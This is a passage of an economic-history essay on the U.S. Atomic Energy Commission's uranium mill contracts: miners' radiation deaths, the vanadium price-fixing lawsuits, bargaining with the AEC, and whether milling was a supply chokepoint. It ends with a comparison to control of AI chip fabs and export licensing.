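The mill contracts did not limit radiation in the mines. Uranium ore gives off radon, a radioactive gas whose decay products can lodge in the lungs and cause cancer. Ventilation removes most of the danger. The contracts contained general "health and safety" terms because the Public Contracts Act, a 1936 law on government suppliers, required them. The Department of Labor believed these terms covered mines controlled by the mills but not independent mines. It set no standard for uranium mines until 1967 and sent no inspectors, so the terms had little effect even where they applied. According to *The Uranium Miners*, a chapter of the report by ACHRE, a federal advisory committee on radiation experiments, 410 of the 4,100 miners in a federal study of the Colorado Plateau had died of lung cancer by 1990. About 75 such deaths were expected.

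The AEC held that it had no authority over health conditions in private mines, because the law let it regulate uranium only after miners had removed it from the ground. Its general counsel repeatedly gave this advice, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona accepted it in *Begay*. But the AEC might have been able to impose safety terms as a buyer. Merril Eisenbud, an industrial hygienist at its New York office, recommended in 1948 that it put health requirements in its contracts with mine operators, and that office required plants that processed beryllium, a toxic metal, for the AEC to meet exposure limits. Officials in Washington rejected the idea for uranium. From 1959 the AEC enforced radiation limits in mines on land it leased out, using its powers as landlord. ACHRE could find no clear reason why it had not made ventilation a condition of its uranium contracts. *Begay*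 did not settle whether it could have, because the court dismissed the case, ruling that people could not sue the government over policy decisions of this kind. An appeals court upheld that result in August 1985, in a ruling summarised in ELR's *Begay v. United States* (1985). Because the AEC had no contract with most independent miners, it would have had to apply a ventilation clause to them through the mills, as it had done with its minimum ore prices.

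## Did the mills have power of their own over miners and over the AEC?

The ore-price clauses in the mill contracts protected miners from companies that had previously set prices with little competition. In *Union Carbide and Carbon Corporation v. Nisley* (1961), the Tenth Circuit appeals court upheld a jury's finding that Union Carbide and Vanadium Corporation of America had conspired to fix what they paid independent miners on the Colorado Plateau. The court also concluded that the companies could no longer control the price of vanadium ore after April 1948, when the AEC guaranteed a minimum. The companies' bargaining position with the AEC was strongest in the programme's first years, when the agency wanted more uranium and had almost no other domestic suppliers.

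### The prosecution and the lawsuits

Federal prosecutors indicted the two companies in June 1946, alleging a conspiracy to monopolise the vanadium trade. On 2 September 1948 they dropped the indictment and filed a criminal information, a charge that does not need a grand jury. The information named Union Carbide and three of its subsidiaries, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *United States v. Union Carbide and Carbon Corp* (1955). The charges did not cover uranium or what the companies had done as government buying agents during the war.

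The AEC therefore signed its first mill contracts with companies that another part of the government was prosecuting. Its lease of the Durango mill to Vanadium Corporation took effect five weeks after the new charges. The AEC had little choice if it wanted private mills, because it had no other private suppliers yet.

The criminal case ended on 2 June 1957, according to the Tenth Circuit's opinion, which doesn't give the outcome. The prosecutors probably never won a verdict at trial, because the opinion mentions no conviction, and a conviction would have counted as evidence in later private lawsuits.

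Three private lawsuits followed in 1958. In one, 36 independent miners sued for themselves and about 350 others. In another, Frank Nisley and his partner, Wilson, sued over the failure of their small mill at Gateway, Colorado. John Wade, Thomas Curran and their associates brought the third, over mining claims on the Navajo Reservation that they had sold. Plaintiffs normally had four years to bring such suits, but the federal prosecution and a wartime law had suspended that limit, so they could seek damages going back to October 1938.

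### How the companies bought ore

From 1938 to 1948 the two companies owned the properties that produced about 80 percent of the Plateau's vanadium ore, and they owned or ran most of the mills. They also made almost all the country's ferrovanadium, the alloy that steelmakers bought. Independent miners had few other buyers for their ore.

In September 1938 a vice-president of U.S. Vanadium, Union Carbide's subsidiary, wrote to the company's production manager in Colorado about independent miners who were shipping ore to Europe and Japan. One miner had told him he was paid 42 cents a pound for the vanadium oxide in low-grade ore and 60 cents for the uranium oxide. "We could, of course, run all this business out," the vice-president wrote, but he warned against hinting at it. Five days later he recommended buying properties, and possibly building a small plant in Utah, to prevent competition.

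U.S. Vanadium published its first ore prices in 1939, offering 21 cents a pound for the vanadium oxide in ore that contained 2 percent. The company estimated that mining its own ore cost the same amount. When Vanadium Corporation began buying ore in 1940, it paid the same price, and witnesses and documents indicated that the two companies had agreed on it. Both raised the price to 31 cents in 1942 and kept it there until 1958.

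The company also tried to keep other mills from starting. Its production manager testified that it built a road to mines above the Gateway mill, stripped the easily reached ore and hauled it about 65 miles to Uravan, although this ore cost more than ore from the company's own mines nearby. He said the company wanted to "keep another vanadium operation from getting started". This happened before Nisley and Wilson took over the mill in 1941.

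The companies argued that 21 and 31 cents were fair market prices, since no other mill on the Plateau paid more and demand for vanadium was often weak. The Tenth Circuit acknowledged that there was no direct evidence of what the price would have been in a free market. It let the jury rely on government wartime prices and on the companies' profits, including a disputed calculation that they could have paid 80 cents and still made money. The jury settled on 40 cents, an estimate close to what the vice-president had heard export buyers were paying in 1938.

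The evidence that the two companies cooperated is strongest for prices and for discouraging newcomers. They apparently did not cooperate on everything, since Vanadium Corporation refused to let Union Carbide's geologists into its mines during the war.

### The government-agent defence

From May 1942 to February 1944, U.S. Vanadium bought ore for the Metals Reserve Company, the government's wartime metal buyer, and could pay any reasonable price up to 50 cents a pound. In March 1943 it agreed to pay Vanadium Corporation 48 cents, plus haulage, for ore containing 1.5 percent vanadium oxide. Many independent miners got much less for ore of the same grade, and some did not know that U.S. Vanadium was free to pay more.

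The companies argued that antitrust law did not apply to a government agent. The Tenth Circuit agreed that an agent was immune while carrying out government policy within its authority. But nothing in the contract authorised U.S. Vanadium to fix prices or seek a monopoly, so the company was liable if it used its buying powers to do either. The trial judge had told the jury that this was true even if officials knew of the purchases and tacitly approved them.

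Wade and Curran lost because the court treated the government's own decisions differently. In 1943 U.S. Vanadium had bought two-thirds of their rights to prospect a large area of the Navajo Reservation. Within days another Union Carbide subsidiary was exploring it for uranium under secret Army orders. Wade and Curran did not know about the Army's interest, and in 1944, while in debt, they sold their remaining lease for $12,500. A jury valued it at $200,000, which the law tripled to $600,000. The appeals court reversed the judgment because an Army officer had ordered the purchase and set the price. The lease passed to the AEC, which rented it to Vanadium Corporation.

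Nisley and Wilson kept their $40,000 award, which was also tripled. The federal government had ended their wartime milling contract, but the jury could conclude that U.S. Vanadium had delayed their ore by about six months before that. Nisley also testified that a company official had refused to let him into the uranium business. The court thought underfinancing or bad management might explain the mill's failure equally well, but left that judgement to the jury.

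### What the miners were owed for uranium

The miners also claimed payment for uranium, which the mills had long received in the vanadium ore without paying for it. The jury estimated that the ore held one pound of uranium oxide for every six of vanadium oxide. A ton of 2 percent ore would therefore contain 40 pounds of vanadium oxide and about 6.7 pounds of uranium oxide. A miner received $12.40 for the vanadium oxide, at 31 cents a pound. At the jury's postwar value of $2.50 a pound, the uranium oxide was worth $16.67, more than the miner received for the whole ton.

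The Tenth Circuit rejected most of the uranium claim. Until the bombing of Japan, the law forbade the companies to disclose that they were recovering uranium. Their contracts with the Army were not meant to yield a profit, and most of the uranium came from old tailings. Fewer of these excuses applied after the war. U.S. Vanadium started paying miners for uranium in January 1946, at 30 cents a pound, and Vanadium Corporation followed in the spring of 1947, at 50 cents. In 1947 the government paid U.S. Vanadium $9.00 a pound for its uranium products and Vanadium Corporation about $4.71. Milling costs explain some of the gap, but the AEC's revised schedule of 1951 guaranteed miners a base price of $3.50 a pound for most ore.

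The table shows how the appeals court changed the result.

| Claim | Jury's finding | Appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Vanadium the companies bought for themselves, 1938 to March 1948 | 40 cents a pound | Upheld |
| Vanadium U.S. Vanadium bought for the government, 1942–44 | 50 cents a pound | Upheld |
| Vanadium, April 1948 to May 1958 | 35 cents a pound | No damages |
| Uranium, 1943 to August 1945 | $1.25 a pound | No damages |
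| Uranium, September 1945 to March 1948 | $2.50 a pound | Only uranium traceable to government sales, at the price the companies received |
| Gateway mill | $40,000, tripled | Upheld |
| Navajo Reservation lease | $200,000, tripled | Reversed |

Under the first finding, a miner who sold a ton of 2 percent ore at 31 cents was underpaid by $3.60. If U.S. Vanadium had bought the same ton for the government at that price, the miner would have been underpaid by $7.60. The court sent the miners' case back for new calculations on this basis and, over one judge's dissent, let the 350 unnamed miners claim their shares. The Supreme Court dismissed a petition for review later in 1962.

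The Continental Ore Company, which had bought the Gateway mill's output, brought a separate suit. A jury found for Union Carbide and Vanadium Corporation, but the U.S. Supreme Court set aside the judgment and ordered a new trial in *Continental Ore Co. v. Union Carbide & Carbon Corp.* (1962). The Court held that the trial judge should have admitted evidence that a Union Carbide subsidiary, acting as Canada's wartime purchasing agent, had shut Continental out of the Canadian market.

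In the miners' case, damages stopped in April 1948 because the AEC's first price circulars changed the market. The AEC guaranteed at least 31 cents a pound for vanadium in uranium ore, and more than 20 companies eventually ran mills under its programme. None paid more than the minimum for vanadium, and several paid nothing for it. The Tenth Circuit concluded that the two companies could not have controlled the ore price under these conditions, although they still dominated ferrovanadium.

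The AEC's minimum was the price the two companies had agreed on in 1942. The agency may have adopted the going rate. Miners thus gained a guaranteed buyer and a much better price for their uranium, but no increase for their vanadium.

### Why a sole buyer might pay well

A monopsonist usually buys less to hold prices down, which makes sense when it pays every seller the same price. Suppose one mill will sell the AEC 200,000 pounds of uranium at $8 a pound, and another, with poorer ore, will sell 100,000 pounds at $12. If the AEC must pay both the same price, buying from the second mill adds $2 million to its bill, or $20 for each extra pound: $1.2 million for the second mill's uranium and $800,000 more for the first's. If the AEC negotiates separately with each mill, the extra uranium costs $12 a pound.

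Separate contracts let the AEC pay a high-cost mill more without raising the price it paid other mills. If extra uranium had been worth $15 a pound to the agency, it would have signed with that mill under separate contracts but not under a uniform price.

The AEC also had very few sellers at first. When one buyer faces one seller or only a few, economists call the market a bilateral monopoly. Neither side can dictate the price. If a mill needs $8 a pound to cover its costs and a reasonable profit, and the AEC's next-best source would cost $12, any price in between leaves both better off than no deal, and the two sides bargain over which it will be. The seller is in a stronger position when the buyer needs uranium urgently, because a cheaper mill that will open in three years is a poor substitute for uranium now.

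This describes the AEC's position fairly well from 1947 to 1951, when it had two private suppliers. But the companies' leverage was limited. In a December 1948 policy statement that the Tenth Circuit quotes, the AEC's raw materials manager, John Gustafson, wrote that even an accelerated Plateau programme would supply little compared with the country's needs and with foreign sources. The AEC went ahead partly to use idle plants and to build an industry that could expand quickly in an emergency.

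A company also lost bargaining power once it had built a mill. If the contracts had let the AEC cancel, the agency could then have demanded a lower price, and a company that foresaw this might have refused to build. The AEC therefore gave up some of its later power to get the mills built.

### A company without a contract

Northwest Uranium Mines, the company near Dawn's mill that failed to get a contract in 1957, had no such protection. Mining investors started it in 1955 and found its ore with a radiation detector in a small plane. Another federal agency agreed to help pay for the drilling.

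Northwest asked the AEC for a mill contract in July 1957. Over the next ten weeks its general manager telephoned the Grand Junction office, raised the matter with the AEC's raw materials director in Washington and approached the Grand Junction manager at Moab before getting a full meeting. AEC officials explained that they had to review policy because ore reserves were growing. On 28 October the AEC announced that it would stop expanding production. It then suspended its officials' authority to negotiate contracts it had not already approved in substance.

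Northwest's trustee and an affiliated company, Silver Buckle, sued the government for $5 million in lost profits. They argued that the AEC's price guarantees, speeches and publicity amounted to an offer to buy all workable uranium ore. The Court of Claims disagreed because the published guarantees covered only certain ores, Northwest had delivered nothing, and a mill contract was too complicated to exist without negotiation. The court accepted that no reasonable business would have gone further without a contract, but without a larger investment Northwest had no legal claim if the AEC refused to sign one.

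Silver Buckle took over the leases in 1958 and sold ore to Dawn, which had a mill contract. Dawn agreed to buy at least 60 tons a day, but the ore had to average 0.20 percent uranium oxide, later 0.19. The deposit averaged only about 0.12 percent, so Silver Buckle had to mine selectively and stockpile the poorer ore. It earned about $821,000 and still lost money. In March 1960 it sold the leases to Dawn for about $1 million.

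Dawn had to pay at least the Circular 5 price for independent ore, but it could decide what grade to accept and how much to buy beyond its contractual share. These decisions mattered as much to Silver Buckle as the price did. The AEC had also refused repeated requests for special arrangements at the Dawn mill, so its contract with Dawn effectively protected the company from a local competitor.

### The market promised in 1956

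The AEC's need for new mills had fallen quickly because miners had found so much ore. Known reserves rose from 5 million tons in 1953 to 27 million in 1955 and 63 million in 1956. The AEC kept the totals secret until December 1956, so a company negotiating before then knew less about the national supply than the AEC did, although people in the industry knew roughly how large the discoveries near Grants were.

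When the AEC promised in May 1956 to keep buying until the end of 1966, it expected known reserves to be badly depleted by 1962 without further exploration. By October 1957 it was worried about having too much uranium instead. Jesse Johnson argued that expanding beyond projected needs and then cutting back sharply would hurt both industry and the government.

The AEC could limit new contracts at once, but its 1956 promise covered even undiscovered ore until the agency partially withdrew it in November 1958. The AEC kept the promise for earlier reserves because their owners had relied on it when developing them. This was probably fair dealing, and it may also have reduced the risk of lawsuits. Existing contracts remained in force.

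The withdrawal hurt some companies much more than others. A company with a mill and proven ore could usually extend its contract to 1966, and a new discovery was now less likely to bring a competitor into its district. A prospector who found good ore in December 1958 had no assured government market and, in practice, no private one.

### Bargaining over the stretch-out

The AEC needed the mills' agreement to reduce deliveries before 1967, so in the stretch-out of November 1962 it offered to buy an extra pound later for each pound a company postponed.

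During the three years of negotiations, some companies began cutting production as early as 1963, under letter agreements that let them make up the missing deliveries if the talks failed. They could help the AEC immediately without giving up their existing contracts. Albrethsen and McGinley report that 11 companies took part, but they list only ten, including Union Carbide, which signed two contracts.

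The offer was less generous than it looked. A company with costs of $5 a pound would make $3 on uranium it delivered at $8 in 1964. If it postponed the delivery to 1967, it would receive that profit three years late. In return it could sell an extra pound in 1969 for $5.85, under the formula described earlier, and make 85 cents. At an annual interest rate *r*, its gain in 1964 dollars would be:

**gain per postponed pound = $0.85 ÷ (1 + r)⁵ − $3.00 × [1 − 1 ÷ (1 + r)³]**

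The company would gain about 15 cents at 6 percent interest but lose about 22 cents at 10 percent. The calculation assumes that costs stay the same, although a mill running below capacity would probably have higher costs per pound. It also leaves out the benefit of keeping the mill open until power companies began buying uranium, which may have been the main attraction. The possible loss could help explain why some companies declined.

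The AEC's case is that it gave private companies a reliable market, built an industry that met its military needs, and then reduced purchases without breaking its contracts. It had no duty to buy more after the contracts expired in 1966, but it offered to. In the example, the extra pound cost the government $5.85 even though it already expected more uranium than it needed.

A mill owner could answer that the AEC had created the surplus. The agency had urged companies to find ore and build mills, then changed the terms of its future purchases three times in a little over six years. It was practically their only customer, so they could not sell elsewhere. In the stretch-out, the AEC also asked them to wait for money it had already agreed to pay for future deliveries, in exchange for later sales at a lower price.

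On balance, the AEC had the stronger position after 1957, because it could refuse new contracts. But it couldn't change existing contracts without the companies' consent, and it wanted their mills to survive. Established mill companies probably did better from the bargaining than anyone else in the industry. Independent miners depended on the terms that the mills and the AEC negotiated, and companies like Northwest had no contract to bargain with. Even the stretch-out left the AEC with more uranium than it wanted, so in January 1969 it asked the companies to propose cuts to their last two years of deliveries. It accepted some further cuts.

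## Was milling really the chokepoint in the uranium supply?

A chokepoint is a stage of a supply chain that nearly everything passes through and that is hard to replace or bypass. The mills were a chokepoint for American miners from 1947 to 1970, but much less of one for the AEC, which got most of its uranium from abroad until about 1960. From the mid-1950s, a company with enough ore could usually build a new mill in about a year.

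### Five tests

In *Weaponized Interdependence*, the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) distinguish two kinds of power that a government gains from authority over a network's hubs. It can cut others off, which they call the chokepoint effect, or use the hubs to gather information about others, the panopticon effect. A government may have one without the other. They argue that the United States and its allies could do both with international financial messaging, but that with the internet, the United States could only gather information because it lacked the domestic institutions to make companies cut other countries out.

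In *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, Drezner (2020) defines weaponized interdependence as a bargaining advantage over others in a "contained system", which presumably means one they cannot easily leave. American miners were in such a system, because until May 1958 they could not lawfully sell to anyone outside it. But the AEC could buy from other countries.

These ideas suggest five tests for the mills: how few firms ran them, how much time and money it took to replace one, whether all the uranium passed through them, whether the government had legal authority over them, and whether it could measure what went in and out. Farrell and Newman write about states that coerce other states, but the AEC mostly dealt with American companies, so the legal test was easier to meet.

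| Test | 1947–53 | 1954–58 | 1959–70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few firms | Yes: two private companies until June 1951, five by the end of 1953 | Less so: 22 private mills by the end of 1958 | No: 27 private mills in 1961, fewer later |
| Hard to replace | Partly, because a new mill needed ore that few companies had | No: most new mills took 10 to 15 months | Not technically, but the AEC signed few new contracts |
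| All uranium passed through | Domestic uranium only; over two-thirds of the supply was foreign | Domestic uranium only; over three-fifths was foreign | Domestic uranium only; the foreign share fell from about half to nothing |
| Legal authority | Yes | Yes | Yes, although private sales were now lawful |
| Measurable flows | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Building another mill

Albrethsen and McGinley record contract and start-up dates that show how quickly companies could add milling capacity. Reopening an idle vanadium plant took five months at Durango and eight at Uravan. Climax needed 10 months for its new mill at Grand Junction, Rare Metals 11 at Tuba City, and Gunnison Mining 14 at Gunnison, Colorado. Some mills took longer, such as Union Carbide's new Rifle mill at 19 months and Anaconda's Bluewater mill at 22.

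These times leave out the earlier work of proving the ore, testing a process and negotiating with the AEC. Dawn, for example, opened its mill in August 1957, about two years after hiring its metallurgist.

Mills were also fairly cheap. Northwest Uranium Mines estimated that a 400-ton mill would cost $2.1 million, or $5,250 per ton of daily capacity. At that rate, replacing all 18 mills running in June 1958, which could treat about 14,000 tons a day, would have cost about $74 million, less than the AEC spent on domestic concentrate in five months of that fiscal year. This is only one company's estimate for a mid-sized mill, but the true cost would have to be several times higher before only a government could afford to build the mills.

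In the early years, a newcomer's main problem was finding ore. The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Statistical Data of the Uranium Industry* (1970) puts known reserves in 1952 at 7,346 tons of U3O8, less than six times what the mines shipped that year. A company that wanted to compete with the vanadium producers could not be sure of having enough ore to keep a mill running until it recovered its cost. By 1956 known reserves had reached 164,055 tons, about 19 times that year's shipments.

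### When ore outran the mills

Once miners found more ore, the mills could not keep up. The same statistics show how much uranium oxide was in the ore that miners shipped to mills and buying stations, and how much the AEC bought in concentrate.

| Calendar year | U3O8 in ore shipped, tons | U3O8 in concentrate bought, tons | Concentrate as a share of ore |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 810 | 459 | 57% |
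| 1952 | 1,289 | 874 | 68% |
| 1954 | 3,541 | 1,700 | 48% |
| 1956 | 8,433 | 5,958 | 71% |
| 1958 | 14,004 | 12,437 | 89% |
| 1960 | 18,844 | 17,637 | 94% |

Some uranium always stayed in the tailings, so the share could never reach 100 percent. But if the mills had treated all the ore shipped in 1954 and recovered 85 percent of its uranium, they would have produced about 3,000 tons instead of 1,700. Most of the difference was probably in stockpiled ore. The AEC's ore purchases rose from 169,975 tons in fiscal 1953 to 805,898 in fiscal 1956, then fell to 222,156 in fiscal 1958 as new mills opened.

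Milling therefore held back domestic production most clearly around 1954, after the two original companies had lost their duopoly. The AEC's ore stockpiles also made it easier for new companies to build mills, so the milling shortage did not give existing mill owners much lasting power.

### Uranium from abroad

Foreign suppliers sold the AEC finished concentrate, which never went through an American mill. The table compares the AEC's purchases from domestic mills, as Albrethsen and McGinley record them, with its imports. For most years the import figures come from the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2011*, converted from pounds to tons.

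| Fiscal year | Domestic concentrate, tons | Imports, tons | Domestic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 115 | 2,150 | 5% |
| 1950 | 323 | 2,750 | 11% |
| 1953 (calendar year) | 1,163 | About 2,470 | 32% |
| 1955 | 2,125 | 3,800 | 36% |
| 1958 | 10,078 | 16,111 | 38% |
| 1960 | 16,394 | 18,000 | 48% |
| 1965 | 11,240 | 4,000 | 74% |
| 1970 | 4,010 | 0 | 100% |

The *Summary of Semiannual Status Report to the President* estimates that 10 percent of 1953 receipts came from Canada and 58 percent from overseas. The overseas uranium came mainly from the Belgian Congo. Shipments from the Shinkolobwe mine there had dropped sharply since July 1952, when open-pit mining ended and the ore was getting poorer. Officials still expected about 1,700 tons a year. South Africa made its first deliveries in April 1953. It had three uranium plants running and expected to open nine more within two years. By fiscal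 1958 Canada was the largest foreign supplier, with 9,459 tons, compared with 6,652 tons from overseas.

When two companies did all the private milling, their mills provided about a twentieth of the government's new uranium. Losing either the Rifle or the Naturita mill in fiscal 1949 would have cut the total supply by less than 3 percent. By fiscal 1960, domestic mills provided almost half of the total. The largest company supplied about 14 percent of domestic purchases over the whole programme. If its share was the same in fiscal 1960, losing it would have cut the total supply by nearly 7 percent. The AEC could therefore have lost a larger share of its uranium from one company's failure in 1960 than in 1949, even though milling was much less concentrated by then.

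Foreign uranium was also cheaper. According to a 1951 document in U.S. State Department files, uranium had no world market, and the United States based what it paid on the cost of production. The document discusses paying $3.40 to $3.90 a pound for about 10,000 tons from the Congo over four years. American mills received an average of $10.10 a pound in fiscal 1951. If the AEC had wanted only the cheapest uranium, it would have had little reason to buy from American mills.

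The AEC bought from domestic mills because it wanted more uranium than foreign mines could provide, and because a war might interrupt imports. In December 1949 its general manager, Carroll Wilson, said that the United States could continue making atomic bombs from American ore alone if it lost its Belgian and Canadian supplies, according to the New Zealand Press Association. Domestic mills provided only about a ninth of the new supply that fiscal year, so they mattered more as insurance than as a source of uranium. Without imports, the country would have had to make far fewer bombs or draw on its stocks.

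The AEC had much less authority over foreign producers. Until May 1958, a Canadian government corporation, Eldorado Mining and Refining, was the only buyer and seller of Canadian uranium. The AEC could negotiate with Eldorado, but it could not assign quotas to Canadian mines as it later did to American ones. It controlled imports because it was the only American buyer until 1968.

About 62 percent of the uranium the AEC bought came from the United States, 23 percent from Canada, and 15 percent from Australia, South Africa and the Congo, according to a table in the trade journal Nuclear Engineering International. The table's Canadian figure covers only 1956 to 1967, so the true American share was probably a little lower.

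### Enrichment as a harder chokepoint

Milling uses ordinary industrial chemistry. Enrichment is harder because it separates uranium-235 from the other main isotope, uranium-238, which is chemically almost identical and only slightly heavier. The Congressional Research Service's *The Front End of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* explains that plants must repeat the separation many times to raise the share of uranium-235 from about 0.7 percent in nature to 3–5 percent for most power reactors, or more than 90 percent for weapons.

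Such plants took longer to build than mills, even for the government. In mid-1956, the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission reported completing all the plants in an expansion programme authorised four years earlier, in July 1952. They also cost far more. *The Federal Uranium Enrichment Program and the Criteria and Full Cost* (Montange, 1986) puts the cost of improving the existing enrichment plants in the 1970s at $1.5 billion. Even if prices had doubled since 1958, that would be about ten times the $74 million estimated above for replacing every mill running in 1958.

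According to Montange, the federal government was always the only domestic supplier of enrichment and, until about the 1970s, the only supplier to the non-communist world. It could therefore set prices and conditions freely. Enrichment also gave it some control over concentrate, because a foreign mill could sell its concentrate anywhere, but an American power company could not use it if nobody would enrich it. By 1974 the government restricted the enrichment of foreign uranium for use in American reactors, and that September Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy held hearings on changing the restrictions, according to a later hearing record of the U.S. House of Representatives.

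Not all uranium went through enrichment, however. The Hanford reactors used natural uranium, and Canada later sold power reactors that needed no enriched fuel. But the AEC owned Hanford too, so no private mill could supply a rival bomb-maker in the United States.

The enrichment monopoly eventually failed too. In 1974 the government stopped accepting new orders, which Montange says forced foreign governments to develop their own plants. By 1986 it had three government-owned competitors: Eurodif, led by France; Urenco, owned by West Germany, Britain and the Netherlands; and a Soviet exporter. An enrichment supplier was harder to replace than a mill, because it took years and state money rather than a mining company and a contract.

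### Scarcity by contract

A stage of production can have few suppliers because few firms have the knowledge or equipment, or because the only buyer will deal with just a few. One way to tell which was true of uranium milling is to ask whether another firm could have fulfilled a contract if the AEC had offered one more.

In 1947 it would probably have gained little, because only the vanadium companies could have delivered concentrate soon. By October 1957 it would probably have gained another mill, since Northwest wanted to build one, though its poor ore might have stopped the project.

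The AEC's Canadian purchases show the same change. In 1958 the AEC held options that would have kept them at about 11,000 tons a year until the end of 1966. But its imports from all countries were only about 4,000 tons in fiscal 1965, so it evidently didn't use most of those options. It had also released 5,500 tons of its contracted Canadian uranium to Britain. The domestic share of supply rose in the 1960s mainly because the AEC stopped buying abroad, even though American mills were producing less.

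Some companies had no contract for reasons other than AEC policy. The Shawano Development Corporation asked the AEC about building a full-scale mill near Baggs, Wyoming, but Albrethsen and McGinley report that it had too little ore and money. Such cases became less typical as reserves grew, and from late 1957 an AEC contract was usually harder to get than a mill.

### Control after the shortage

There is a strong case that milling was not a chokepoint after the first few years. Companies could copy a mill, the AEC helped them do it, and large amounts of uranium came from elsewhere. Even in the late 1940s, the two vanadium companies supplied only a small part of the AEC's uranium.

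But the AEC could control mines through the mills even if mills were not scarce, because almost all domestic ore passed through them. Phosphate plants and other miscellaneous sources provided only 0.4 percent of the AEC's domestic purchases. Ore had to be extraordinarily rich to skip the mills. In April 1958 the Lisbon Uranium Corporation delivered 22 tons that contained nearly 23 percent U3O8, more than 70 times the average grade of the ore the AEC bought. The AEC sampled it and sent it straight to its refinery at Fernald, Ohio.

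The AEC also used the mills to gather information. It analysed their concentrate, received their operating data every month, and used confidential company data to estimate national reserves. This resembles Farrell and Newman's panopticon effect, and it worked as well with 27 mills as with two.

Measurements were better for concentrate than for ore. At Climax's mill, recorded shipments over 19 years differed from recorded production by less than 0.1 percent. At Durango, Albrethsen and McGinley note an "unaccountable loss" of 809,253 pounds of U3O8, about 8 percent of what went into the mill. Poor sampling or unmeasured losses to tailings could explain it, but an inspector could not have used Durango's records to rule out a sizeable diversion.

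The AEC's power over mines arguably came from its money, and the mills were only a convenient place to apply it. Evidence from the late 1960s supports this view. AEC purchases equalled 98 percent of domestic concentrate production in fiscal 1966, but only 60 percent in fiscal 1969, as mills produced more for private customers. Miners still needed a mill as much as before, but the AEC's allocations no longer limited their output in practice, because a mill could now sell the extra uranium to someone else.

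## Is control of the mills like control of chip fabs, or of the chips themselves?

The AEC's mill contracts resembled control of chip fabs more than control of chips. They applied to a few fixed plants before the product was made, and they gave the government influence over the many other businesses that needed those plants. But the mills were in the United States, and the AEC bought nearly everything they made. The leading chip fabs are mainly in Taiwan and private companies buy most AI chips, so the US government relies mostly on export law.

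### From design to data centre

Several companies help make each AI chip. A designer such as Nvidia works out the circuits and sends the design to a fab, usually one owned by Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). The fab uses light to print the design, layer by layer, on a disc of silicon called a wafer. Each wafer yields dozens of logic dies, the pieces that do the calculations.

A logic die also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory dies that supply data fast enough to keep it running. A packaging plant joins the two. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* explains that leading chips use a method called CoWoS, which places logic and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Ordinary packaging can't fit enough connections between them. Server makers then build the packaged chips into computers and sell them to data-centre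 owners.

Every stage has few suppliers. The table's figures for foundries, the fabs that make chips designed by other companies, come from TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026), and its memory figures come from Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). *Keep the Future Human* (2023) identifies ASML, a Dutch company, as the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. The other estimates come from Epoch AI.

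| Stage | Main companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon | Over 90% of CoWoS capacity and high-bandwidth memory by value, 2025 |
| Most advanced printing machines | ASML | All |
| Foundries, all types of chip | TSMC, Samsung, SMIC | 72.5%, 5.9% and 5.4%, second quarter of 2026 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | 50%, 33% and 18%, second quarter of 2026 |
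| CoWoS packaging | TSMC | Nearly all |
| Ownership of AI computing power | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | 71%, end of 2025 |

TSMC's share depends on how the market is defined. Zeng (2026), of the research firm IDC, forecasts 44 percent for 2026 under a broader definition that includes companies that manufacture their own designs. For AI chips, even 72.5 percent is probably too low, because Epoch AI reports that TSMC has the vast majority of the world's capacity at 3 and 5 nanometres, the trade names for two recent generations of manufacturing.

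TSMC's competitors Intel and Samsung both had 2-nanometre products on the market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC did, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). These were Intel's own laptop processor and Samsung's own phone processor, so they don't show that either company can win large orders from AI chip designers.

A new fab needs far more money and time than a uranium mill did. TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in May 2020 and began volume production there about four and a half years later, in late 2024. In April 2024 it put the cost of three planned Arizona fabs at more than $65 billion, or about $22 billion each. The mill that Northwest Uranium Mines proposed in 1957 would have cost $2.1 million, or roughly $25 million at today's prices, so a fab costs almost 900 times as much.

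### Following chips after the sale

A government that controls chips has to track a small, valuable object from one owner to the next. The main tool is the export licence. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring one for chips above a set performance level bound for China. A year later it extended the requirement to slightly weaker chips and more countries, according to *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the department's export controls.

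The rules have changed often since then. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences worldwide, but the Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce it. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for licences to sell Nvidia's H200 and less advanced chips to China.

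A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 tightened controls again. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the rule rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule and restored earlier licence requirements. It also added requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because buyers there might pass chips on, though qualifying buyers with American parent companies are exempt. The rule also restricts data centres that rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies.

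Whether an exporter needs a licence can depend on who the buyer is, which may be hard to establish. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, is the best-known example. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, recounts that in October 2023 the Commerce Department acted to block sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. Three weeks later, a newly registered Singapore entity took ownership of Megaspeed, which became a certified Nvidia cloud provider four days after that.

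Megaspeed ended 2023 with $5.7 million in cash and no experience of running data centres. It then obtained billions of dollars in financing and bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips. Its main customer was the Chinese company Alibaba, but sellers shipped the chips without licences because Megaspeed was formally a Singapore company. Nvidia reportedly put it on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other companies that had bought Nvidia chips kept supplying it.

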